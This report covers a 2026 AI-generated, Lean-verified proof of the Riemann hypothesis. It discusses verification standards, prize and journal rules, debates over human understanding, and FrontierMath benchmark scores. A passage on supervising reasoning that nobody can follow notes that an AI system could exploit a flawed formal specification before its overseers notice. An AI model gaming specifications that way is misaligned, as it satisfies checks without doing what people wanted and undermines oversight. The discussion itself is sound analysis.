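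This is probably the best evidence against a hidden exploit. An exploit in the original would have had to survive the rewriting and then pass all six kernels, with far less code around it. But the same company and AI model produced the rewrite, so a version from outsiders would be stronger evidence. One developer complained online that he was about 70 percent of the way through his own version, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, when Anthropic published its version.

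### What people understand so far

No mathematician had read even the compact edition in full when Sernau released it, and it came with no paper. IT之家 estimated that the edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, but the estimate is worthless because it relies on a 250,000-page figure that was a joke.

Rubinstein has made the most careful attempt to explain the argument. He posted a 164-page draft the day after Alpöge's announcement and a 265-page version a day later, both written with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The draft covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two estimates that it proves using published theorems.

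The draft reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, stated in terms that number theorists already use, but proves none of them outright. The Lean code contains a complete proof, so the gaps are only in the explanation. Still, a specialist cannot yet learn from the draft why the main inequality is true.

Rubinstein has also outlined the argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very big. Similarly, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 must be 0. The proof uses elliptic curves and theta functions to impose both constraints, and from them obtains the estimates that lead to the 1/2 in the hypothesis.

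Two much longer accounts follow the Lean code more closely. The rh-lean-roadmap project has published one of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki one of 1,155. AI wrote much of both, and by the start of December nobody had completed an independent human review of either, according to Root.cz. The accounts can help a reader find the code that proves a given step, but they carry the risks that the First Proof referees found in AI-written prose. A mistake in either account would not affect the formal proof, but it could mislead readers about how the proof works.

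James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, said he was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem. But he called a proof by AI "slightly unsatisfying", and pointed out that people do not yet fully understand the argument. International Business Times reported that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said on the day of the release that a proof people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", because it would complete a partly known dictionary between different branches of mathematics. Alpöge thinks the hypothesis should have a simple proof, and that the difficulty of this one may mean mathematicians still lack the right framework.

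There may also be a human proof to compare it with. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on his own proof without AI. Masullo's manuscript is 940 pages long, and according to thezvi, he says it still has problems and is far from ready. It has no Lean version, so mathematicians are checking it by reading.

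## When journals, prizes and problem lists accept a machine-generated proof

A day after Alpöge released his proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Journals and prize committees take years to decide. They also want what a proof checker cannot supply, such as an author who takes responsibility for the work and a fair account of who contributed what. They have previously dealt with a proof that was too long to referee.

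### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no way of packing equal balls fills more than about 74 percent of space, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, announced a proof he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of prose and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The prose reduced the conjecture to a very long list of calculations, which a computer carried out.

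The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, appointed 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were "99%" certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer's work. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees would never do so because they had run out of energy. The *Annals* published a version of the proof anyway in 2005.

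Its editors also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. Referees check the human part, which reduces the theorem to a computation, in the usual way. They need not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against rounding errors, programming mistakes and faulty hardware.

Hales wanted more certainty than the referees' 99 percent, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to write a formal proof, which he thought might take 20 years of work. He and about 20 collaborators finished it in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and published their paper in *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* in 2017. The formal proof removed the referees' remaining doubt nine years after the *Annals* had published the original proof.

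Hales's referees could read the human argument but could not certify the computer's part. The problem is almost the reverse for Alpöge's release on the Riemann hypothesis, where several checkers have accepted the computer's part but there is no complete human argument to referee. A journal following the *Annals* policy would have only a four-page note to send to referees.

### Journals, arXiv and the mathematical societies

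Many publishers wrote their first rules on AI in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. In February, the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many of them follow, stated that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and are responsible for the whole paper. Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones Mathematicae*, and Cambridge University Press, which publishes *Forum of Mathematics*, introduced similar rules that year.

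The committee's disclosure rule covers using AI to write text, make images, and collect or analyse data. It does not mention using AI to find a proof, but hiding that use would clearly violate the rule's intent. These rules also do not require a formal proof, so editors can welcome a Lean file or ignore it.

Taking responsibility for an AI-generated proof is harder than taking responsibility for a paragraph that an AI system has polished. Lean allows Alpöge to vouch for parts of his proof in which he is not yet an expert, but it cannot check whether Claude borrowed an idea without credit. A Lean version of the First Proof solution that followed Schwartz's paper without citing it would still have compiled.

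At least one refereed journal specialises in formal proofs. The first volume of the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, in 2025, included *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a paper about the project behind Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The journal accepted it three and a half months after submission. Even this paper is a prose article in which two mathematicians explain what they formalized and how, rather than a bare Lean library.

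Moderators at arXiv screen papers but do not referee them, so a proof can appear there without anyone having checked that it is correct. In January 2023 arXiv told authors to report significant use of AI tools, not to list the tools as authors, and to take full responsibility for the content. It has since threatened a one-year suspension for unchecked AI output to enforce that responsibility, but it does not require a formal proof.

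The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, and national bodies such as the American Mathematical Society have influence through their prizes and, for many national societies, their journals. They do not certify individual theorems.

### The Erdős problems website

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs the main online list of Erdős problems. On the list, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. He explained this in October 2025, after an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in published papers.

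Anyone can post a claimed proof in the comments, which the site does not verify. A problem's status changes when Bloom is persuaded. A Lean proof is not required, but the site adds a separate label to solutions that have one. Tao and others keep a companion list that records what AI contributed to each problem.

This standard is looser than a journal's, which is reasonable because Bloom can correct a wrong label in a minute, while a journal's retraction is slow and embarrassing. The difference matters to forecasters because "the website lists the problem as solved" is a convenient way to settle a question but depends largely on one person's judgment.

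### What Lean users ask for

In December 2025 Jason Rute, a former mathematician, complained in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) that the Lean community had no clear standard for claims about famous problems. He wrote that people with no mathematical training were starting to offer Lean code as proof that they were right. He did not want to turn them away. He had twice seen outsiders prove theorems close to his own field in unreadable papers, which specialists had still refereed.

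He first required that the code compile, which many of these submissions failed to do. He also wanted the proof to match a challenge file written by someone trustworthy. He would allow some extra axioms, since one might stand in for an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but estimated that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Taken literally, this estimate would make Axiom Math's recent extension of the Riemann proof eight times as hard to trust, because it assumes three outside theorems.

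Rute's requirements are the same for human and AI proofs, so they do not rely on authors being honest about who wrote the code. Honest authors can also fail them without realizing it. Boris Alexeev, who later guided ChatGPT through the unit distance formalization, said in the discussion that he had posted proofs without knowing they used `native_decide`. He thought that when nobody is trying to cheat, the biggest danger is a wrong formal statement.

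Timothy Chow, another participant, pointed out that a famous conjecture is the easier case, because experts can agree on a formal statement before anyone claims a proof. Journals will far more often receive ordinary preprints, which may contain lemmas that nobody else has ever stated. Chow thought the average referee would find it very hard to work out whether the Lean version of such a lemma matches the prose version. Elliot Glazer, who also took part, expected these referees to be confused about what they still had to check, and the best advice he could think of was to consult a Lean expert.

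Glazer also imagined a website called didiprovetheriemannhypothesis.com, where a visitor could paste in a Lean proof and get either congratulations or the first error. He suggested starting with a less famous problem.

When Rute wrote, he did not know whether anybody used comparator. By August 2026, Anthropic was calling it "the standard validation tool" when it announced Claude's partial result on the zeta function. So Lean users have settled on a fairly clear test in less than a year, mostly by using it.

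### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Institute asks for more than any of these bodies. Its board adopted the current rules, which appear in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), on 26 September 2018. A solution can win a prize only if it meets four conditions:

- A "qualifying outlet" has published it.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
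- It answers the questions in the problem's official description.

A qualifying outlet normally needs a named editorial board, an editor who knows which experts to ask, a published refereeing process, and a place on the publication list of MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature. The institute may waive any of these if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is probably correct. In 2010, under earlier rules, it awarded Grigori Perelman the prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture even though he had posted his proof on arXiv and never sent it to a journal.

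To judge whether a solution is generally accepted, the institute may look at what independent researchers have published about it, how often conferences discuss it, and which awards it has won. If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area. The deliberations stay secret for 50 years, and the institute does not have to explain its decision.

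Only a complete solution can win a prize, so OpenAI's claimed existence proof for Yang–Mills theory would not qualify even if Woit's objection to it fails. The official problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above that of empty space.

Under the *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts no direct submissions and gives would-be winners no further guidance. OpenAI's decision not to claim the Navier–Stokes prize therefore has little practical effect. The institute can consider the result anyway, though OpenAI could still refuse the money, as Perelman did.

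Port recounts in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Perelman objected that the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered essential to his own. Under the current rules, the institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody else published earlier, and it may include that person in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy both AI-assisted teams used, would have a strong case for a share of any Navier–Stokes prize.

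The rules do not mention AI, but they provide for an award to "one person", or to several solvers "or their heirs", so Claude is not a plausible winner. It is less clear whether someone counts as the solver if they chose an approach and an AI system then outpaced them. If the institute cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may award no prize. It can reconsider if new information emerges, but only after another two years.

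### Applying the rules to the Riemann hypothesis

Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do (The Week, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The BBC published his remarks on 2 December (SBS News, *AI가 수학 난제 '리만 가설' 풀었다면…상금 14억 원은 누가 받을까*).

Two days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute gave a fuller answer in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It acknowledged that computers and formal verification were much less advanced when it devised the rules, but held that the principles behind the rules "remain valid". Those principles, it said, concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

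The Clay Mathematics Institute does not seem to doubt that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published in September, said only that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". In December the institute used no such qualifier when it described the announcement that a proof had been "found and formally verified" as a moment of enormous historic significance. But it is waiting for "the required state of rigorous human understanding".

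That phrase goes further than the 2018 rules, which require general acceptance but do not mention understanding. Because Lean had checked the proof, many mathematicians accepted within days that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although nobody could explain the whole argument. The December statement suggests that the institute would not consider such acceptance enough. The institute has not amended the rules, but it has sole authority to interpret them.

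The two-year wait may not have started yet, because it runs from publication in a qualifying outlet. IBTimes Australia reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account by December 2026. The institute could consider a prize in late 2028 only if it relaxed its conditions and treated Alpöge's release as the publication. If a journal took seven years to publish the proof, as the *Annals* did with Hales's, the institute could consider a prize around 2035 at the earliest. IBTimes Australia also reports that the award is waiting for "formal verification" to finish, but the software finished the verification in November.

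The wait made sense when reading a proof was the only way to find an error in it. For the Riemann proof, two more years will probably add little confidence that the theorem is true. But somebody still has to work out which ideas were new, who had them first, and how to explain them, and the extra time could help a lot with that.

### What each body asks for

Compiling the code, checking its axioms and matching its statement to a challenge file all test correctness. Referees also check correctness, but they judge exposition and whether the authors cite earlier work as well. The rules on disclosure and AI authorship are mainly about credit and responsibility. Clay's "general acceptance" requirement depends on both correctness and exposition, because mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof by coming to understand it.

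| Body | Who vouches for correctness | Must authors disclose AI use? | Formal proof | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Mathematics*, policy adopted after the Hales case | Authors and referees | Not covered by this policy | Not required | Correctness |
| Journals following the 2023 publishing rules | Authors, then referees | Yes, though the rules do not mention finding proofs | Not required | Responsibility and credit |
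| arXiv, 2023 rules and newer penalties | Authors only | Yes, if significant | Not required | Responsibility and credit |
| International Mathematical Union and national societies | They do not certify theorems | Depends on the journal or prize | Depends on the journal or prize | Credit, through prizes |
| Erdős problems website | Bloom, with help from volunteers | A companion list records AI's part | Welcomed and labelled | Correctness |
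| Lean users, 2025–26 | Proof checkers, plus people who read the statement | No | Required | Correctness |
| Clay Institute, 2018 rules and 2026 statement | Referees, mathematicians generally, then a committee | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the rules | Correctness, credit and exposition |

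## Whether a human must understand the proof

When the Clay Institute asks for "rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof, it could mean any of three things:

1. A human must check every step of the proof.
2. A human must check the statement, to make sure the proof is of the right theorem.
3. A human must understand why the theorem is true.

So far, people have done only the second for the Riemann hypothesis.

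Checking every step of a proof is different from understanding it. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove this, suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the pattern continues. You can check each of these steps and still not see why the sums are squares. If you lay out n² coins in a square, you can make the next larger square by adding n coins down one side, n along the bottom and one in the corner, which is 2n + 1 coins. The calculation is the same, but the picture shows why the sum is always a square.

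### Checking every step

The four-colour theorem first led philosophers to argue about whether a human must understand a proof. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. The computer then showed, through calculations nobody could do by hand, that none of those arrangements could occur in such a map.

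The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians could survey earlier proofs, or read them through and take them in, but their belief in this one rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, announces results with proofs too long for anyone else to follow. The Martians trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof.

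Tymoczko's Simon is more like Claude than like Lean, and nobody accepted the Riemann hypothesis because Claude vouched for it. In his 1980 reply to Tymoczko, Paul Teller argued that people need to survey a proof in order to check it, but that whether they can survey it doesn't determine whether it is a proof. If Teller is right, another reliable way of checking will do.

Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four color theorem in 1879, and human readers missed its mistake until Percy Heawood found it 11 years later. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq that covered both the human and the computer parts of the modern argument.

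The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a better case for human readers in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it, simplify it and use it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. Nobody, they argued, will do this for a long, dull, machine-generated proof. They described a programmer who returns to his computer after some hours to find 20,000 lines of verification and the word "VERIFIED", and asked why he should believe it. *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants* (jzsfvss, 2026) makes a similar case against Lean, arguing that peer review deserves trust because trained people hold each other to account over years.

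One answer is that people can apply this social process to the checker. Programmers have attacked, repaired and rewritten Lean's kernel for years, and every proof it checks benefits from that work. Another is that readers choose what to read. Within days, people shortened the Riemann proof and began to explain it because it was famous, but few of OpenAI's 700 manuscripts will get such attention. De Millo and his co-authors also described two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who reached contradictory results. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake.

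A mathematician may understand their own proof and still not be certain it is correct. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Scholze kept going until he finished the theorem behind the Liquid Tensor Experiment because he doubted he could ever rebuild the argument in his head, and that afterwards he wasn't certain it was right.

Mathematicians have never checked every logical step of a proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. As far as Nesterov knows, nobody has submitted an article with proofs in that form. Referees have always checked the steps that looked doubtful and trusted the author with the rest.

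Buzzard asks for Lean code instead of AI-written prose, and is the clearest example of a mathematician who would rather trust the machine. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's code proves Fermat's last theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". The set theorist Asaf Karagila takes the opposite attitude. He says in *Blog posts from 2026* (Karagila 2026) that he has not read a Lean proof that ChatGPT generated, and does not intend to. Some readers thought this was a reason to disregard his other criticisms of OpenAI's work. But hardly anyone needs to read such a proof, and a critic should instead run the checkers and read the statement.

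In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Riehl defended a rule that AI-generated text should count as a proof only if it is written in ordinary language and accompanied by a formal verification. She acknowledged that this holds AI to a higher standard than people. Her reason is that human authors usually have more evidence than they write down. They can often supply a missing argument, and even when the written proof contains a mistake, the theorem is often true. Matteo Capucci added a related point on Category Theory Zulip (2025), that readers can relate to human thinking and so trust it more.

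Timothy Chow first objected to the rule, arguing that the origin of a properly vetted argument should not matter. Two days later he had come to like the double standard more, since mathematicians who dislike AI-generated proofs might come to value Lean as a defence against them. But he then warned that most authors will lie about using AI if admitting it means months of work in Lean. Rute had met a PhD student who kept quiet about getting a key idea for his thesis from a language model. Alpöge's release would not yet have counted as a proof under Riehl's rule, because it had no prose version.

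### Checking the statement

Hardly anyone disputes that a human must check the formal statement, because the kernel cannot check whether it matches what the author meant. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks who wrote the formal statement and whether they finalized it before the AI system started work. If one system wrote both the statement and the proof, a successful check shows mostly that the two are consistent with each other.

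AI systems can help check statements too. Several systems could translate the same conjecture separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This would catch many slips, but the systems could all misread the conjecture in the same way, so somebody still has to know what mathematicians meant by it. That person doesn't have to be the one relying on the proof. For example, Mathlib's reviewers had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it.

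Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, is also concerned with who is able to check what AI companies claim. To test a company's claim about a model, outsiders usually need access that the company can withdraw. Anyone who has a proof and its statement can check it without permission. He would put four questions to a company that announces a result:

- Is the complete argument public, including the understanding behind it?
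- Who chose the problem and its wording, and when?
- Who has checked the result independently?
- Is there a named person whom other mathematicians can question about it?

The Riemann release does well on the second and third questions and badly on the first. Alpöge has answered questions in public, which is an improvement on the ten results OpenAI published in August. Collas complains that those manuscripts listed no one to contact.

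### Supervising reasoning that nobody can follow

If people need to check only the statement, they may be able to supervise machines whose reasoning they can't follow. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) offers this as an answer to the problem of supervising AI systems that produce more than people can check, which AI researchers call scalable oversight. Miranda's colleagues had complained that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim and trust. He replies that in mathematics nobody has to read it all, because Lean can check the long argument while a person checks the short claim at the end. He admits that the person must understand that claim, along with its definitions and assumptions.

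The Riemann proof is about the best example his argument could have. People who could not follow the reasoning established within a day that it was valid. But the statement was short, other people had written it beforehand, and mathematicians could test its definitions against facts they already knew.

Miranda wants to go much further. He thinks most of what people care about, even love, can be expressed mathematically, so that much of supervision consists of asking the right question. Asking the right question is hard even for simple software. Suppose you want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and you demand a formal proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets your demand, because an empty list has nothing out of order. You also have to require that the output contain exactly the numbers you put in.

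Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis observed in 1979 that the specification of a real-world system can be about as long as the system itself. A supervisor would then still have to read something very long.

Perhaps a formula could define love, but nobody could check that it was right. Mathematicians can settle whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly by checking the definition against known properties of the function. There is no agreed list of facts that would separate a correct definition of love, or of fair treatment, from one that is slightly wrong. An AI system that looks for the easiest way to satisfy a definition could find the error before its supervisors did.

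Miranda himself discusses a limit that follows from Gödel's discovery that some true statements have no proof. He suggests that if reality is continuous, this limit may not matter, though he thinks nobody can find out whether it is. The continuity of reality seems irrelevant, because the checking happens in a formal system like Lean's whatever the physical world is like. But Gödel's limit does little harm to supervision, because if a statement has no proof, the AI system cannot deliver one and the supervisor can see that it hasn't. A badly chosen statement is harder to notice, because the AI system can still deliver a valid proof of it.

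Even in mathematics, people cannot state everything they want in formal terms. They could write the Riemann hypothesis in two lines of Lean, and they received a proof of that statement. Many of them also wanted to learn why the primes behave as they do, but nobody knows how to write that request in Lean.

### Understanding why a theorem is true

William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, made the classic case for understanding in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In a passage that Collas quotes, he wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston thought that the quarrel over the four-colour proof arose because mathematicians who believed the theorem also wanted to know why it was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

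Early in his career, William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, that others abandoned the subject within a couple of years. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he "was killing the field", though plenty remained to discover. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought, and many of them took up the subject.

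Tao said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and compared it to strip-mining a landscape, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. A year earlier, he had explained on Lean Zulip that people looking for a proof learn from the strategies that fail, and that some of what they learn shows in how they write the proof up. He worried that a machine-generated proof could pass every test without providing any of these lessons.

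Eric Vergo answered that AI systems could keep a better record than people, since a computer can store every failed attempt while "chalkboards get erased". Tao agreed. In his experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results. So how much people learn from an AI-generated proof depends partly on what its author chooses to release. Omni's *AI-chefen* reports that Andrew Granville of the University of Montréal found Alpöge's four-page note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before publishing it. Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, but also called it a historic milestone.

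There is a good case for not requiring that a human understand the proof. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and all of them became unconditional at once. Understanding can also come later. According to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, by early October Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine had found a more intuitive route to Claude's partial result of August on the zeta function and gone beyond it. He compared Claude to big machines that dig a treasure out of an archaeological site, and himself to someone who wants to know how it came to be buried there.

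Even a wrong proof can teach people something. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge. Kempe's failed proof of the four colour theorem is an example. Heawood adapted its method to show that five colours are enough for any map, and Appel and Haken's proof of the theorem developed the same ideas.

It is less obvious why the understanding has to be human. The usual reason is practical, since ideas from one proof help with the next. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. But AI systems may be able to use those ideas without us. Buzzard concluded from Anthropic's Fermat code that AI-generated formalizations are now "robust enough to be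 built upon". Collas thinks that choosing good definitions is still a human task, though he knows of nothing that would stop a machine from learning it. If machines do learn it, the practical argument becomes much weaker, and people would still want to understand mathematics, but mainly for its own sake.

### Litt's library

In a February 2026 essay, Litt imagined a library, written by superintelligent AI, that contains every possible proof. A human mathematician could read any book in it but never prove anything new. Litt finds this future attractive. According to Howlett, he thinks that mathematicians "would be unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". Litt says his own job would not change, because it already consists of trying to understand things.

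With unlimited time, a short program could already produce such a library. It would generate every possible text in order of length and keep the ones that Lean accepts as proofs. Nearly all of them would be worthless, such as proofs of 1 + 0 = 1 with pointless detours. Most of the work would be finding the books worth reading and making sense of them, which supports Litt's view that there would be plenty left to do. But people might not do this work better than the AI that wrote the library.

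Collas is also untroubled by the loss of new theorems to prove. Mathematicians already assume that another trained person could have found any of their results, he writes, and this has never spoiled the experience of working them out. He thinks machines will make it harder to be first, but people will still be able to go from being confused to understanding for themselves.

The prospects for funding this work are less encouraging. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes the unwritten rules of his profession: mathematicians get no credit for definitions, explaining other people's work counts against them, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". If machines prove the theorems, universities will have to start rewarding work that mathematicians have long looked down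 on.

### Disagreements about correctness and about purpose

In March 2026, Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* asked readers whether they would be satisfied by a Lean proof of P ≠ NP that they could not understand. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Someone can find such a proof unsatisfying and still accept that the conjecture is true. So one way to sort the disagreements is to ask which would remain if everyone were certain that the proof was valid and that its formal statement accurately expressed the conjecture.

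| Who | Position | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzard | A Lean proof of a checked statement establishes a theorem | Correctness |
| jzsfvss | Lean cannot replace human peer review | Mostly correctness |
| Miranda | People can check the question and leave the proof to Lean | Correctness |
| Riehl | AI-generated proofs need both Lean and prose | Both |
| Collas | Anyone can check a proof, but people must still turn it into shared understanding | Both |
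| Tao | A proof can be correct and teach mathematicians very little | Purpose |
| Maynard | The Riemann proof is a milestone, but slightly unsatisfying | Purpose |
| Litt | With every proof available, mathematicians would still have their real work to do | Purpose |

Buzzard and Tao therefore disagree less than they seem to. According to de Moura, when people write to Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, he tells them to check the proof in Lean first. More checking can settle disagreements about correctness, as it largely did for the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but not disagreements about what mathematicians should value.

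De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had passed checkers that members of the community built themselves. He thinks the remaining suspicion is mainly ethical, and includes accusations that AI companies steal data and use too much water.

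## Choosing a measure of progress

To forecast what AI systems will prove, you need to measure how fast they are improving. A good measure uses the same tasks every time, so that a higher score means a better system rather than an easier test. It also needs reliable grading, a maximum score well above the current best, and a known connection to the ability you want to forecast. No current measure has all of these. The main options are problems with numerical answers, competition proofs that people grade, formal proofs that Lean checks, and unsolved problems.

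### FrontierMath and numerical answers

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released the benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its original, unpublished problems, which ranged from hard undergraduate questions to ones that might occupy a new PhD student. The leading models solved less than 2 percent, and Tao thought the hardest problems might remain unsolved by AI for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Models improved quickly, so in July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them, typically by spending a few weeks on a small research project and condensing the result into one question.

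A system answers by submitting a short Python function that returns a whole number, a formula or another mathematical object. It can reason at length and run code first, but only the answer counts towards its score, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). This makes grading quick and cheap, but a system can get full marks without a proof. If asked for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers, for example, a system could add up the first few, notice that the totals are squares, and answer 1,000,000 without knowing why the pattern continues.

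Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar case, in which Jay Pantone of Marquette University found that models had solved two of his Tier 4 problems validly but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. On another problem, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have skipped much of the work by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about.

Requiring a numerical answer also restricts which problems a benchmark can include. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, whose writer has helped choose problems for numerical-answer competitions, reports that making such problems creative is surprisingly hard and that other problem-setters have found the same.

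### Tier 4 from launch to saturation

The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 6 percent to 97.6 percent in 14 months. Two of the 50 problems are public and do not count towards the score. Where only a percentage is available, the table gives the nearest whole number of problems.

| Month | System | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
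| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 (corrected set) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 (corrected set) |

Manifold's betting market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the launch score as 6.25 percent. The May score comes from AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*.

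In September Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no earlier system had solved. Pantone, who set the problem, said that this time the solution was close to his own. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure further progress.

The last two scores in the table are on a different version of FrontierMath from the first six. OpenAI, which funded the test, had found more errors in it than expected. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42 percent of the original 350. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all the scores went up, but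 the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

A system that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong. Tier 4 had 19 faulty problems, so a perfect system would have scored only about 60 percent if it matched none of their recorded answers. The rise from 48 percent in May to 88 percent in June therefore reflects improvements to the test as well as a better model.

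The first six scores are not fully comparable with one another either. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on how much text models could use on each problem tenfold because they kept reaching it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In January 2026, it found faults in two problems and adjusted the affected models' scores. Its staff tested some models by hand on the companies' websites instead of with its usual software. Google's co-mathematician is a system that coordinates several AI agents. The company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model scored 19 percent by itself.

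Another concern is that OpenAI has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those problems, compared with 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch kept to itself. The gap is not statistically significant, and if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, one would expect a gap in the other direction.

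### Extrapolating the scores

A benchmark score cannot go above 100 percent, so extending it in a straight line soon gives nonsense. Forecasters often use a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, climbs fastest at 50 percent, and then levels off:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the score t months after launch, m is the month in which the score reaches 50 percent, k controls how steep the curve is, and e is about 2.718. The odds are easier to work with. They are the number of problems solved divided by the number not solved, and on a logistic curve they grow by the same factor every month.

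At launch the best model solved three problems and failed 45, so its odds were 1/15. In October the best model solved six and failed 42, for odds of 1/7. The odds had grown by a factor of 15/7, or about 2.14, in three months, which gives

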